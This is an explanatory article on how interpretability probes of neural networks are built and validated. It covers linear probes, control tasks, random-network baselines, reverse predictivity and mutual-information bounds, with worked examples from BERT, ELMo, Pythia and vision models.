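# Interpretability probes: how they are validated and what their results show about a model's computation

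## What is a probe, and what claims is it asked to support?

A probe is a measurement of a neural network's internal activations, used to infer what the network represents or how it computes. Most commonly, researchers run a trained model on many inputs, save its activations as vectors of numbers, and train a small classifier to predict some property of the input from those vectors, such as whether a noun is plural or whether a statement is true. If the classifier succeeds on new inputs, the vectors carry information about the property. Researchers have disagreed for most of the method's history about how much more such a result shows.

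### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Most current probing work studies language models, nearly all of which are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are whole words for common words and pieces of words for rarer ones. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) gives an example from Pythia-70m, a small open model with a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. The phrase "The man I saw yesterday" becomes five tokens, numbered 510, 637, 309, 3047 and 11066. These numbers are arbitrary labels, so they don't show that "go" (564) and "goes" (4566) are forms of the same verb. The rarer word "upholds" splits into "up" and "holds", which doesn't separate the verb "uphold" from its ending "s". Whatever Pythia has learned about singular and plural therefore has to show up in the vectors that stand for the tokens.

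The first of these vectors come from the embedding matrix, a table with one row per token. In Pythia-70m each row holds 512 numbers. The vector then passes through six layers, and each layer computes two updates and adds them on. Attention mixes in information from the other tokens (in Pythia, only those to the left). The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a small network that works on each token separately. Leaving out some rescaling steps:

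hidden state after a layer = hidden state before it + attention output + MLP output

A hidden state is the vector a model produces for one token after one layer, so five tokens and six layers give thirty hidden states. Information moves from one token to another only through attention. In the phrase above, the next word should be "is" rather than "are" because "man" is singular. The model predicts that word at "yesterday", three tokens after "man", so attention has to carry the information between them.

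After the last layer the model multiplies the hidden state by its output matrix, also called the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token v a score zᵥ, known as a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(next token is v) = exp(zᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ)

The result is the next-token distribution. Training adjusts the whole chain so that the token that actually comes next gets a high probability. No one labels a hidden state "plural noun" during training, so if the model has come to represent plural nouns, researchers have to find that representation afterwards.

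### The linear probe

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, looked for it in BERT, an older 12-layer model that fills in masked words and has hidden states of 768 numbers. Their probe is a single line:

p(singular | h) = σ(θ · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state of a word at one layer, θ is a list of 768 weights, b is one more number, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any score to a value between 0 and 1. To fit such a probe, a researcher runs the model on sentences whose nouns carry number labels, saves the hidden states at one layer, and adjusts the 769 numbers in θ and b until the predicted probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The researcher then tests the probe on examples that were not used to fit it. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout.

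As a toy example, suppose each hidden state had three numbers, and fitting a probe for "plural" had produced the weights (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −0.5. If "dogs" has the hidden state (1.2, 0.3, −0.4), its score is 2.4 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.4, and the probability of plural is σ(1.4), or about 0.80. If "dog" has the hidden state (−0.6, 0.5, 0.2), its score is −2.1 and the probability is about 0.11. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score measures how far along that direction a hidden state lies. Changes to the hidden state at right angles to that direction don't affect the score.

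For a property with more than two values, the formula becomes softmax(Wh + b), where a matrix W replaces the list of weights. Alain and Bengio (2016) called this version a "probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared their classifiers to thermometers placed at many points in a system, and insisted that taking the reading must never influence the model.

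Researchers prefer linear probes partly because the fitting problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one, and partly because a linear probe can do little computation of its own. It can separate singular from plural nouns only if a flat boundary already divides their vectors in the layer being probed. A larger classifier might compute the answer from other information in the vectors.

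The preference for linear probes also fits the linear representation hypothesis, a widespread conjecture that models represent concepts as directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list plurality, one of the better examples, among the properties for which others have reported a linear direction in the final layer of Llama 2 7B. They also argue that such a claim is well defined only for a stated model, layer, dataset and definition of the property. The definition can greatly affect a probe's accuracy. In a model trained on records of Othello games, linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but accuracy at a middle layer rose to 99 percent once researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours". A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing, because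 the researcher may have chosen the wrong label or too simple a classifier.

In BERT, the number probe found that a noun's hidden state removed nearly all uncertainty about whether the noun was singular or plural at every layer, including the first. This is unsurprising, since "dogs" is plural in almost any sentence and a word list would do as well. The result for masked verbs is more informative, because the mask token is the same whatever word it hides. At the embedding layer, the probe could extract nothing about the verb's number from the mask token. Over the first seven layers, the information rose to near its maximum, so it must have come from elsewhere in the sentence.

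### Probes that need no training

Some measurements on hidden states involve no fitting at all. The best known is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes a hidden state from an intermediate layer and multiplies it by the model's own output matrix, as though that layer were the last:

logit-lens distribution at a layer = softmax(output matrix × hidden state at that layer)

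*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives an example of a logit-lens reading. As a twelve-layer model processes the sequence A B C A B, the token C might enter the top twenty candidates at layer 6 and rise to first place by the final layer. Other fixed formulas also use the model's hidden states. One scores how strongly a hidden state depends on the correct answer to a problem, and another records the layer at which the logit-lens distribution comes close to its final form.

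Researchers use the word "probe" in different ways. Barez and colleagues reserve it for trained classifiers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, likewise put the logit lens in a separate category because it needs neither labelled data nor a classifier, but *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) counts the logit lens as a linear probe. A broader definition, which includes any measurement on hidden states from which someone infers what the model represents or does, is more useful for weighing evidence. Whether a number comes from a trained classifier or a fixed formula, the researcher still has to justify using it to support a statement about the model.

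Trained probes and fixed formulas go wrong in different ways. A trained probe can learn the task from its own training data, so that part of its success comes from the probe rather than the model. A fixed formula learns nothing, but it rests on an assumption. For the logit lens, the assumption is that a hidden state halfway through the model has the format the output matrix was trained to read, and according to both surveys, it may not. An unclear reading at layer 6 could mean that the model's next-word prediction is not yet settled, or only that layer 6 stores its information in a different format.

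### From word vectors to Belinkov's review

People examined hidden states long before they trained classifiers on them. In 1991 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman applied principal component analysis to the hidden states of a small recurrent network as it read sentences word by word. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), the standard critical review, traces the classifier approach to two 2015 papers, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, which predicted grammatical and semantic properties from static word vectors. Others soon applied the approach to the hidden states of translation systems and to sentence vectors.

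Alain and Bengio arrived at the same idea in computer vision. They placed probes along ResNet-50, an image classifier, and had each one predict the picture's category. The error fell almost without interruption, from 94 percent after the first block to 31 percent after the sixteenth. This steady decline interested them because the training objective does not directly require the middle layers to be linearly readable.

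Between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to extract many kinds of information from language models, and they often drew strong conclusions from the results. Belinkov collects examples of these conclusions. One group took a successful probe for tense to mean that the encoder stores readable tense information, while another took low accuracy to mean that the information is absent. Some claimed that a linear probe reveals the features the model itself relies on. Researchers also used words such as "quality", "readability" and "extractability" without defining them.

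Belinkov's review describes a probing experiment as having four parts, which are a model, the data that trained it, a probe, and the data that trained the probe. The final score depends on all four, so a score of, say, 87.8 can't be judged high or low without something to compare it with. He adds that datasets are imperfect stand-ins for the tasks they represent, and that a probe can only find properties somebody thought of in advance. His main objection is that the probe and the model are trained separately, and the model's own task plays no further part once its hidden states have been saved. The score can therefore show that the hidden states correlate with a property, but not whether the model uses that property to make its predictions. Belinkov still thinks probes are useful. With good controls, they support relative claims about how easily a property can be extracted, and combined with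 interventions on the hidden states, they may show which properties the model uses.

The method spread despite this. Barez and colleagues count probing classifiers among the most widely used tools for analysing neural representations, and Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls probes "the workhorse of interpretability". Probes have also moved beyond research. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) cites a paper on building production-ready probes for Google's Gemini models.

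### Four claims of rising strength

Much of the disagreement over probes comes from conflating four claims that each need different evidence.

1. The property is decodable. Some probe must predict it, from hidden states that played no part in the fitting, better than guesswork would.
2. The property is decodable because of what the model learned. The probe's success must exceed what the input text, an untrained network or the probe's own capacity to learn could supply.
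3. The model uses the property. Removing or changing it in the hidden states must change the model's behaviour in the way the claim predicts.
4. The model computes the property at this place, or in this way. The layer, token or set of features that the claim names must be where the work happens, and rival accounts must fail to explain the same results.

Plural nouns illustrate the difference between these claims. The first claim is well established for BERT and many other models, and it is enough for some purposes. Barez and colleagues point out that a safety filter only needs to detect a warning sign, which it can do without anyone knowing the underlying mechanism. The second claim is already harder to support. Because the word "dogs" is plural in form, a high score at layer 5 may not reflect anything that layers 1 to 5 have done. Garg re-examined four influential probe studies of language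 models against a baseline that used only the input text, and found that some of their claims held but the text largely explained others.

On the third claim, Lasri and colleagues point out that a model cannot use information that is not there to extract, so decodability is necessary for use, but it is not sufficient. Solinsky and Pakhomov broke Pythia's activations down into features, which are directions that a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, had learned to pick out. They found that more of these features mark plural nouns than affect the verb when altered. A probe that reads a plural-marking feature with no effect on the verb would score well without showing how Pythia chooses between "is" and "are".

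An effect on behaviour is not enough to support the fourth claim. Lasri and colleagues make a claim of this type when they conclude that number information passes from noun to verb between BERT's third and eighth layers, mostly through other tokens, though they concede that their analysis makes it hard to identify the exact layers. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature in Pythia's fifth layer that strongly and consistently promoted plural verbs when they switched it on at the end of phrases such as "The dogs that the woman sees". Without this intervention, the feature's strength followed the number of the nearer noun, "woman", with which the coming verb does not agree. Pythia was therefore not using the feature to make the verb agree with "dogs", even though switching it on could change the verb.

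## Can a probe succeed on a network that has learned nothing?

A probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing, often scoring far above chance. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained a linear probe to identify the part of speech of each word in a standard collection of parsed English sentences. The probe used vectors from the first of the two context-sensitive layers in ELMo, a 2018 language model, and labeled 97.2 percent of the words correctly. When Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's trained layers with an untrained network, a new probe still labeled 96.3 percent correctly.

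A high score on a trained model therefore has at least two explanations that don't involve anything the model learned. The probe may have learned the task from its own training labels, or information in the input that gives away the answer may remain in the activations whatever the network's weights are. Researchers use a different control to check for each.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang tested how much a probe can learn by itself by giving it a task that no language model could have learned. In the real task, each word in a sentence has one of 45 part-of-speech tags. In the control task, each distinct word in the vocabulary gets a random tag, which it keeps wherever it occurs. If "walk" is assigned the adverb tag, it is tagged as an adverb in every sentence. Hewitt and Liang drew the random tags in the same proportions as in the real task. Because grammar doesn't help predict these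 tags, the probe has to recognise each word from its hidden state and remember its tag.

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), which builds a control task of this kind, explains why memory matters. A probe can learn that the vector for "walk" goes with the label "verb" without any information about the word's role in the sentence. On the real task this shortcut looks like grammatical knowledge, while on the control task it is the only way to score well. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

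selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech results, in percent, were as follows.

| Probe | Hidden states | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
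| Linear | ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The large MLP scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than 21 points higher on the control task. Its 97.3 percent accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, because it could have reached a similar score largely by memorizing. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the same type of probe did slightly better with arbitrary labels (93.0 percent) than with real ones (92.3 percent). Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 reduced memorization while barely lowering accuracy on the real task, but dropout, the usual way to restrain probes at the time, did not reliably help.

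The two probes also made different mistakes. The large MLP often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, and the linear probe did so much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP detected a plural ending and a proper name separately and combined them, which would mean the error came from the probe rather than from ELMo.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A probe on layer 1 of ELMo is 0.6 points more accurate than one on layer 2, and researchers had previously thought that layer 1 represented parts of speech better. But the layer 2 probe is 5.4 points more selective. A plausible explanation is that layer 1 is closer to the word vectors, so a probe can identify the word there and recall its usual tag.

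### What random labels can and can't rule out

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects that the control task is unlike language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag. The best way to solve the task is to memorise each word's tag and guess the most common tag for unfamiliar words. A probe that memorises poorly could therefore look selective even if it is good at working out grammar from other cues.

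*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a related problem. A probe that works by prompting the model scored 74.48 percent on the control task, 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that hidden states can't contain the random labels, so any success on them must come from the probe. The labels are random, but they depend on which word is present, and hidden states usually contain that information, so a control score partly measures the hidden states as well.

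Researchers still use control tasks, choosing labels to test for the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Comparing scores on the real and shuffled labels shows whether the probe detects more than position. All 50 probes at the main layers scored higher on the real labels, by an average of 0.263 AUROC in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B. AUROC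 is the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure.

Other uses of random labels prove less. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), an attention probe, which combines hidden states from many tokens, predicted the final multiple-choice answer of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with 87.98 percent accuracy. The same type of probe trained on random labels reached 28.24 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. But if each question had its own random label, the probe had no pattern to apply to new questions, and even one with unlimited memory would have scored about 25 percent. Such a check can expose a leak between training and test data, but it can't show how much of the computation the attention probe does itself. That question is open here because a linear probe reading one token at a time reached only 31.85 percent.

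Estimating selectivity also takes more data than estimating accuracy. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the data requirements of probing* that selectivity is the difference between two scores that can each be wrong, so the bound on its error is twice as large. These bounds typically shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of training examples, so a selectivity estimate needs about four times as much data to be as precise as a single accuracy estimate. The probing datasets they surveyed ranged from hundreds of examples to more than 100,000.

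More basically, high selectivity does not show that a network's layers learned a property through training, as the last row of the table above illustrates. The linear probe had a selectivity of 20.6 on the untrained network, far above the large MLP's 4.5 on trained ELMo. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to indicate that the representation encodes the property. The untrained network's vectors may well encode parts of speech, but not because its layers were trained.

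### A randomised BERT and a dead salmon

A direct check is to repeat the whole analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this should be routine. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time tested thousands of spots in the salmon's brain, and by chance some seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The paper uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis produces an explanation for a system known to lack the relevant mechanism.

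The paper's simplest example uses a fully randomised BERT and 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. At each layer, the paper averages the token vectors in each sentence, reduces the averages to their principal components (the directions along which they vary most), and checks whether each component correlates with whether the review is positive or negative. Some components pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05, but about one in twenty would do so by chance, and the paper deliberately does not correct for multiple tests. A simple probe on the same random layers also classifies the reviews more accurately than it should if the vectors held nothing relevant.

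The probe succeeds because a random network still gives "wonderful" and "awful" different vectors, and the average of a sentence's vectors retains some information about its words. A probe trained on labelled reviews can learn which features of that average go with praise.

The paper's proposed test measures a trained network against many such random ones:

1. Train the probe on the real model and record its score.
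2. Draw new random weights B times, train a new probe on each resulting network, and record those scores.
3. Compute p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1).

With B = 100 random networks, a model that beats all of them gets p = 1/101, or about 0.0099. With 20, it gets p = 1/21, or about 0.048, so the test need not take much compute.

Comparing pretrained BERT with 100 randomised versions of it considerably changes the results on three common probing tasks. For sentiment, with 1,000 sentences, every layer of pretrained BERT beat random guessing by a large margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomised versions. The later layers did show an upward trend. For parts of speech, with 500 sentences, only BERT's middle layers stayed significantly above the randomised versions, and the effects shrank substantially.

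The remaining task, following a 2024 result by Gurnee and Tegmark, was to predict the latitude and longitude of named places from Pythia-160m, a small language model. The score is R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe predicts. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The token embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, roughly 100 standard deviations above guessing (Z ≈ 100). Adding random layers on top of the embeddings reduced it to about 0.38. The final layers of the trained model beat this random baseline with Z ≈ 25. The two Z values come from different layers, so the drop from 100 to 25 doesn't measure a decline, and a Z of 25 is still very strong evidence that the later layers improved on the embeddings.

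*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts the errors behind such results into four failure modes:

- **Estimation error.** The result changes with the random seed, the dataset or the probe's settings, or the researcher has not corrected for multiple tests.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly, as a linear probe would if the network stored a property along a curve.
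- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well, for instance because more than one mechanism could produce the same behaviour.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim.** The researcher measures one quantity and draws a conclusion about another, such as taking linear decodability as evidence that the network computes the property.

The random BERT example combines estimation error with a mismatched claim. Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and comparison with a random network reveals many mismatches. The paper considers non-identifiability the deeper problem, and this comparison does not solve it.

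### Why random features are often enough

Language makes it easier for a probe to succeed on a random network, because each word enters the network as its own vector. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, give a more general reason to expect probes to succeed. They draw on a classical result about random features, which are functions of the input with randomly chosen, untrained parameters. If a property is a smooth enough function of the input, and the random features are varied and numerous enough, then some weighted sum of them will almost certainly approximate the property as closely as one likes.

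The proof resembles the reasoning behind an opinion poll. Suppose the property equals a weighted average over an infinite population of random features. Drawing d of them and averaging with the same weights gives an estimate whose expected squared error falls in proportion to 1/d. For k properties, an error of at most ε, and a probability of failure of at most δ, it is enough to have

d ≥ k · K² · N² / (ε · δ)

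where K limits the size of any single feature and N measures how complicated a function of the input each property is. Halving the permitted error doubles the number of features this bound requires. Nothing in the formula refers to training the network.

The result covers only properties that the chosen family of features can express, and for a complicated property N may exceed the width of any realistic layer. It also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that a probe will find them from a few hundred labelled examples. A probe's success on a real model could therefore still reflect something the model learned, but the success alone doesn't establish that.

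### Reverse predictivity

Kutluozen and colleagues contrast two kinds of network on which a linear probe would do equally well. In one, which they call a linear world model, the probed properties account for most of the variation in the hidden states. In the other, the properties can be read off linearly, but they make up a small part of a much larger and mostly unrelated representation. To tell these apart they reverse the probe and predict the hidden state from the properties, a measure that Muzellec and Kar had used to compare neural networks with brains. For a list of properties z and a hidden state h,

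reverse R² = 1 − E‖h − (Wz + μ)‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖²

Here E is the average over inputs, and W and μ are the best-fitting matrix and offset. The numerator is the variation in the hidden state that the properties don't explain, and the denominator is the hidden state's total variation.

Suppose a hidden state has 768 uncorrelated numbers, all with the same variance. Two of them are the horizontal and vertical position of an object, and the other 766 have no linear relation to position. An ordinary, forward probe, which predicts the position from the hidden state, has an R² of 1. A reverse probe, which predicts the hidden state from the position, has an R² of 2/768, or about 0.003.

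The researchers tested the measure in a simulation where they knew the right answer. They converted the two coordinates of points in a square into 256 wave-like random features and passed these through a small two-layer network. When the network's weights were random, the forward R² rose close to 1 by a width of about 100 units, so a probe could no longer distinguish the random network from a trained one. The random network's reverse R² stayed near 0.2.

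They then trained networks of 1,024 units to report the coordinates. Both networks had a forward R² of 1.000, but the reverse R² was 0.99 for the one trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.78 for the one trained without it. Weight decay probably raised the reverse R² because a network needs large weights to read a coordinate from a faint direction, so the penalty pushes it to make the coordinates prominent. A lower reverse R² means that more of the hidden state varies for other reasons, not that the network has learned the property less well, since both networks had learned the task perfectly.

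The results for pretrained vision models are mixed. The main test, SVG-World, uses cartoon scenes with four people and two animals. The probe predicts their 12 position coordinates. 3D Shapes, MPI3D and dSprites are standard image sets of simple objects. DINOv3 is a transformer trained on images without labels, and ResNet-50 is the classifier that Alain and Bengio probed. Kutluozen and colleagues also ran the probes on the raw pixels of shrunken images.

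| Model and images | Forward R²: pretrained | random | pixels | Reverse R²: pretrained | random | pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B/16, SVG-World | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.995 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| ResNet-50, SVG-World | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.995 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| DINOv3-B/16, 3D Shapes | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.998 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| DINOv3-B/16, MPI3D | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
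| DINOv3-B/16, dSprites | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.21 |

On SVG-World, a probe on raw pixels locates the people and animals better than a probe on any of the models. DINOv3 must therefore beat its random version because its trained layers preserved information that random layers partly scrambled, especially about the small animals, and not because it discovered the positions. An earlier test with cartoon faces showed the same contrast. Probes recovered the position and size of the face about as well from the random network as from the pretrained one, but for the eyes and mouth, R² was at most 0.23 on the random network, compared with 0.67 to 0.99 on the pretrained one.

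The probe's settings also affect the baseline. With a fixed penalty on the probe's weights, DINOv3 with random weights reached only 0.33 on SVG-World. With a penalty chosen by cross-validation, its score doubled to 0.66, while the pretrained model's score rose only from 0.88 to 0.91. Random features vary much less in size, so the same penalty lowers their score more. A researcher who tunes a probe for the trained model and reuses the settings on the random one will overestimate what training contributed.

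On SVG-World, reverse R² is about eight times higher for pretrained DINOv3 than for its random version. The measure has a ceiling, because 12 properties can explain no more of the variation in the hidden states than the 12 strongest directions contain. In one of the two cartoon styles, pretrained DINOv3 reached 35 percent of this ceiling and the random version reached 5 percent. On photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes, pretrained models reached 28 to 36 percent and random ones 7 to 11 percent. Probes trained on one cartoon style also worked better on the other when the network was pretrained, with an average correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.23 for the random network.

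On 3D Shapes, however, the random network's reverse R² was six times that of the pretrained one. Those images show a single object against a plain background, so its colour, size and position account for most of the variation in the pixels, and the same is true of the activations in a random network that stays close to its input. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore treat high scores on their measures as necessary but not sufficient for a linear world model of the chosen properties. They also found that encoding the same properties differently reversed the comparison between the random and pretrained networks for two of the six pairings of transformer and image set.

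### Are random networks too strict a baseline?

One objection is that a random network is an unfair baseline. It preserves much of its input, so a trained model can score no better and still contain all the information the probe found. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this point for parts of speech. The BERT layers that failed to beat the random networks still contain the part-of-speech information, much of which is already in the token embeddings and survives random layers.

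A probe that beats guessing supports the claim that a property is decodable, but not the claim that it is decodable because of what the model learned. If probes score just as well on 100 networks with random weights, the score gives no reason to credit training.

Similar probe accuracy on a trained and an untrained network doesn't prove that training did nothing, because the two probes may use different information. On parts of speech, a probe on ELMo's second layer was only 0.3 points more accurate than one on the untrained network, but its selectivity was 31.4, compared with 20.6. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe on the untrained network relied on the identity of each word, while the probe on ELMo had to rely more on something the trained layers had produced.

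The conclusion a baseline supports also depends on which weights the researcher randomises. Hewitt and Liang's untrained network received word vectors from trained ELMo, and the Pythia test kept the trained embeddings. The R² of 0.45 for place coordinates may therefore come largely from training, through the embedding table rather than the later layers. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), which tests whether models represent who did what to whom, trains new token embeddings for both its random and pretrained models, then uses the random model's result as a floor in its score.

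| The probe on the trained model does better than | Which supports the claim that |
|---|---|
| guessing, or always choosing the commonest label | the property is decodable |
| the same probe on random labels for each word type | the score is not mainly the probe's memory for words |
| a probe on the input text or raw pixels | the model makes the property easier to read than the input does |
| a probe on trained embeddings followed by random layers | training the later layers made the property easier to read |
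| a probe on a network with all weights random | training made the property easier to read somewhere in the model |

None of these comparisons involves the model's output, so none can show that the model uses the property. Some baselines that sound demanding also cannot test certain claims. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists random rotations of the hidden states among its possible controls, but a rotation preserves everything that a linear probe can read. It could therefore test a claim about individual neurons, but not one about linear decodability.

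Comparing a trained network with even the right random network shows only the combined effect of the many changes training makes to the weights. In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how well a linear decoder could reconstruct each layer's input from its output in image-recognition networks. They subtracted the random network's score from the pretrained network's score to estimate the part due to learning, which varied across architectures. To find out why, they started from random weights and copied over one trained property at a time. Copying the directions in which the trained weights act (their singular vectors) raised the score in 11 of 13 models. Copying how strongly the weights act along each direction, or how often each unit is active, tended to lower it. A small gap between a trained network and a random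 one can therefore hide large effects of training that offset each other.

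## Can a probe measure how much information a layer holds?

A probe can show that a layer holds at least a certain amount of information about a property, but it usually can't measure the total. The total is also of limited use, because no layer can contain more information about a property than the network's input does. Researchers have therefore proposed several other ways to quantify what a layer encodes.

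### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty about the value of a random variable. For a property T that takes the value t with probability p(t), the entropy in bits is

H(T) = −Σₜ p(t) log₂ p(t)

If half the nouns in a text are plural, a noun's number has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin toss. If only a tenth are plural, "singular" is usually a correct guess, and the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits.

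Mutual information is the average reduction in this uncertainty that comes from learning another variable, such as a hidden state R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T | R) is the uncertainty about T that remains for someone who knows R. Suppose half the nouns are plural, and the hidden state contains one on-off signal that matches the noun's number 90 percent of the time. Knowing the signal reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. A signal that is always right carries the full bit, and so does one that is always wrong, because a reader who knows it is always wrong can reverse it. Mutual information depends on what an ideal reader could work out from the hidden state, however the information is encoded.

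An exact calculation needs the true probability of each label given each hidden state, which nobody has. A trained probe supplies estimates q(t | r) instead. Its cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ q(t | r), can't fall below H(T | R) except through sampling error, which gives a lower bound:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy of the probe

Pimentel and colleagues applied this bound to English part-of-speech tags in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. The tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the probe on BERT had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits. BERT's hidden states therefore held at least 3.38 bits of information about the tags, and a probe with lower cross-entropy would raise that bound.

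Some arguments need only a lower bound on the information a layer holds. If a probe can extract the right answer from a hidden state, then the hidden state contains it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) uses probe performance this way to study cases in which the hidden state contains the right answer but the model's output is wrong.

Methods that estimate mutual information without a probe have trouble with vectors as long as hidden states. *MIST* (Gritsai, Richards and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing estimators perform poorly when the data have many dimensions, there are few samples or the true mutual information is high. Its own estimator, a neural network trained on 625,000 synthetic datasets whose mutual information was known, did much better. But the tests used variables with 2 to 32 dimensions, whereas a BERT hidden state has 768.

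### Why a layer cannot add information

Even a perfect estimate would run into the data-processing inequality. If S is the input sentence and f is any computation on it, then

I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

Each layer of a network is computed from the input sentence, so it can preserve or lose information about a property but can't create it. Anything someone could work out from the layer, they could also work out from the sentence by running the same computation first. The network's weights reflect a lot about English, but mutual information doesn't count this knowledge, because it measures what is available to an ideal reader who already knows exactly how sentences and labels are related.

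If different inputs always produce different hidden states, nothing is lost either, and the inequality becomes an equality. Pimentel and colleagues assumed this for BERT. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved it for standard decoder-only transformers, the type behind most current language models. Their argument has three steps:

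1. A transformer's hidden states vary so smoothly with its weights that, for any two prompts, the final hidden states either coincide for every setting of the weights or coincide only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw has no chance of hitting.
2. For any two prompts, there is at least one setting of the weights that gives them different hidden states. This rules out the first possibility.
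3. Gradient descent, run for any finite number of steps, can't move randomly initialised weights into the exceptional set.

The proof doesn't cover rounded weights or activations, and someone could build a counterexample by giving two tokens identical embeddings. But Nikolaou and colleagues made billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same final hidden state.

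The theorem applies to untrained networks as well as trained ones, so the hidden state of a transformer's last token has exactly the same mutual information with any property of the prompt before training as after. True mutual information therefore can't show that training has built a representation, or that layer 10 represents grammar better than layer 2.

A probe can show that information has moved from one token to another. In BERT, the hidden state of a masked verb starts with no information about whether the verb is singular or plural and acquires it from the rest of the sentence. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the sentence as a whole already contained the information.

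Preserved information can also be hard to extract. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that each set of hidden states comes from exactly one text, but that computing that text efficiently is difficult. Nikolaou and colleagues recover the text one token at a time, by running candidate tokens through the model and keeping the one whose hidden state matches. This requires the model and the hidden states at every position, which is far more than a linear probe uses.

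### The strongest probe or a restricted one?

How to choose a probe depends on what it is meant to measure. Pimentel and colleagues define probing as estimating mutual information, and conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. For each estimate, they trained 50 networks and kept the best. Under their definition, there is no distinction between a probe learning the task and a hidden state encoding the property.

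Hewitt and Liang prefer probes with high selectivity, which can't do much of the task by themselves. They observe that if a representation keeps all the information in its input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from it. The strongest probe would then score well on almost any layer, so its scores would show little about how the layers differ.

Pimentel and colleagues also ask why a probe should be penalised for memorising words, since learning a language involves a good deal of memorising. Hewitt and Liang had blamed the "Systems" error on the large probe. Pimentel and colleagues reply that more accurate probes make fewer mistakes overall, so a researcher who uses one is less likely to misread what the model has learned.

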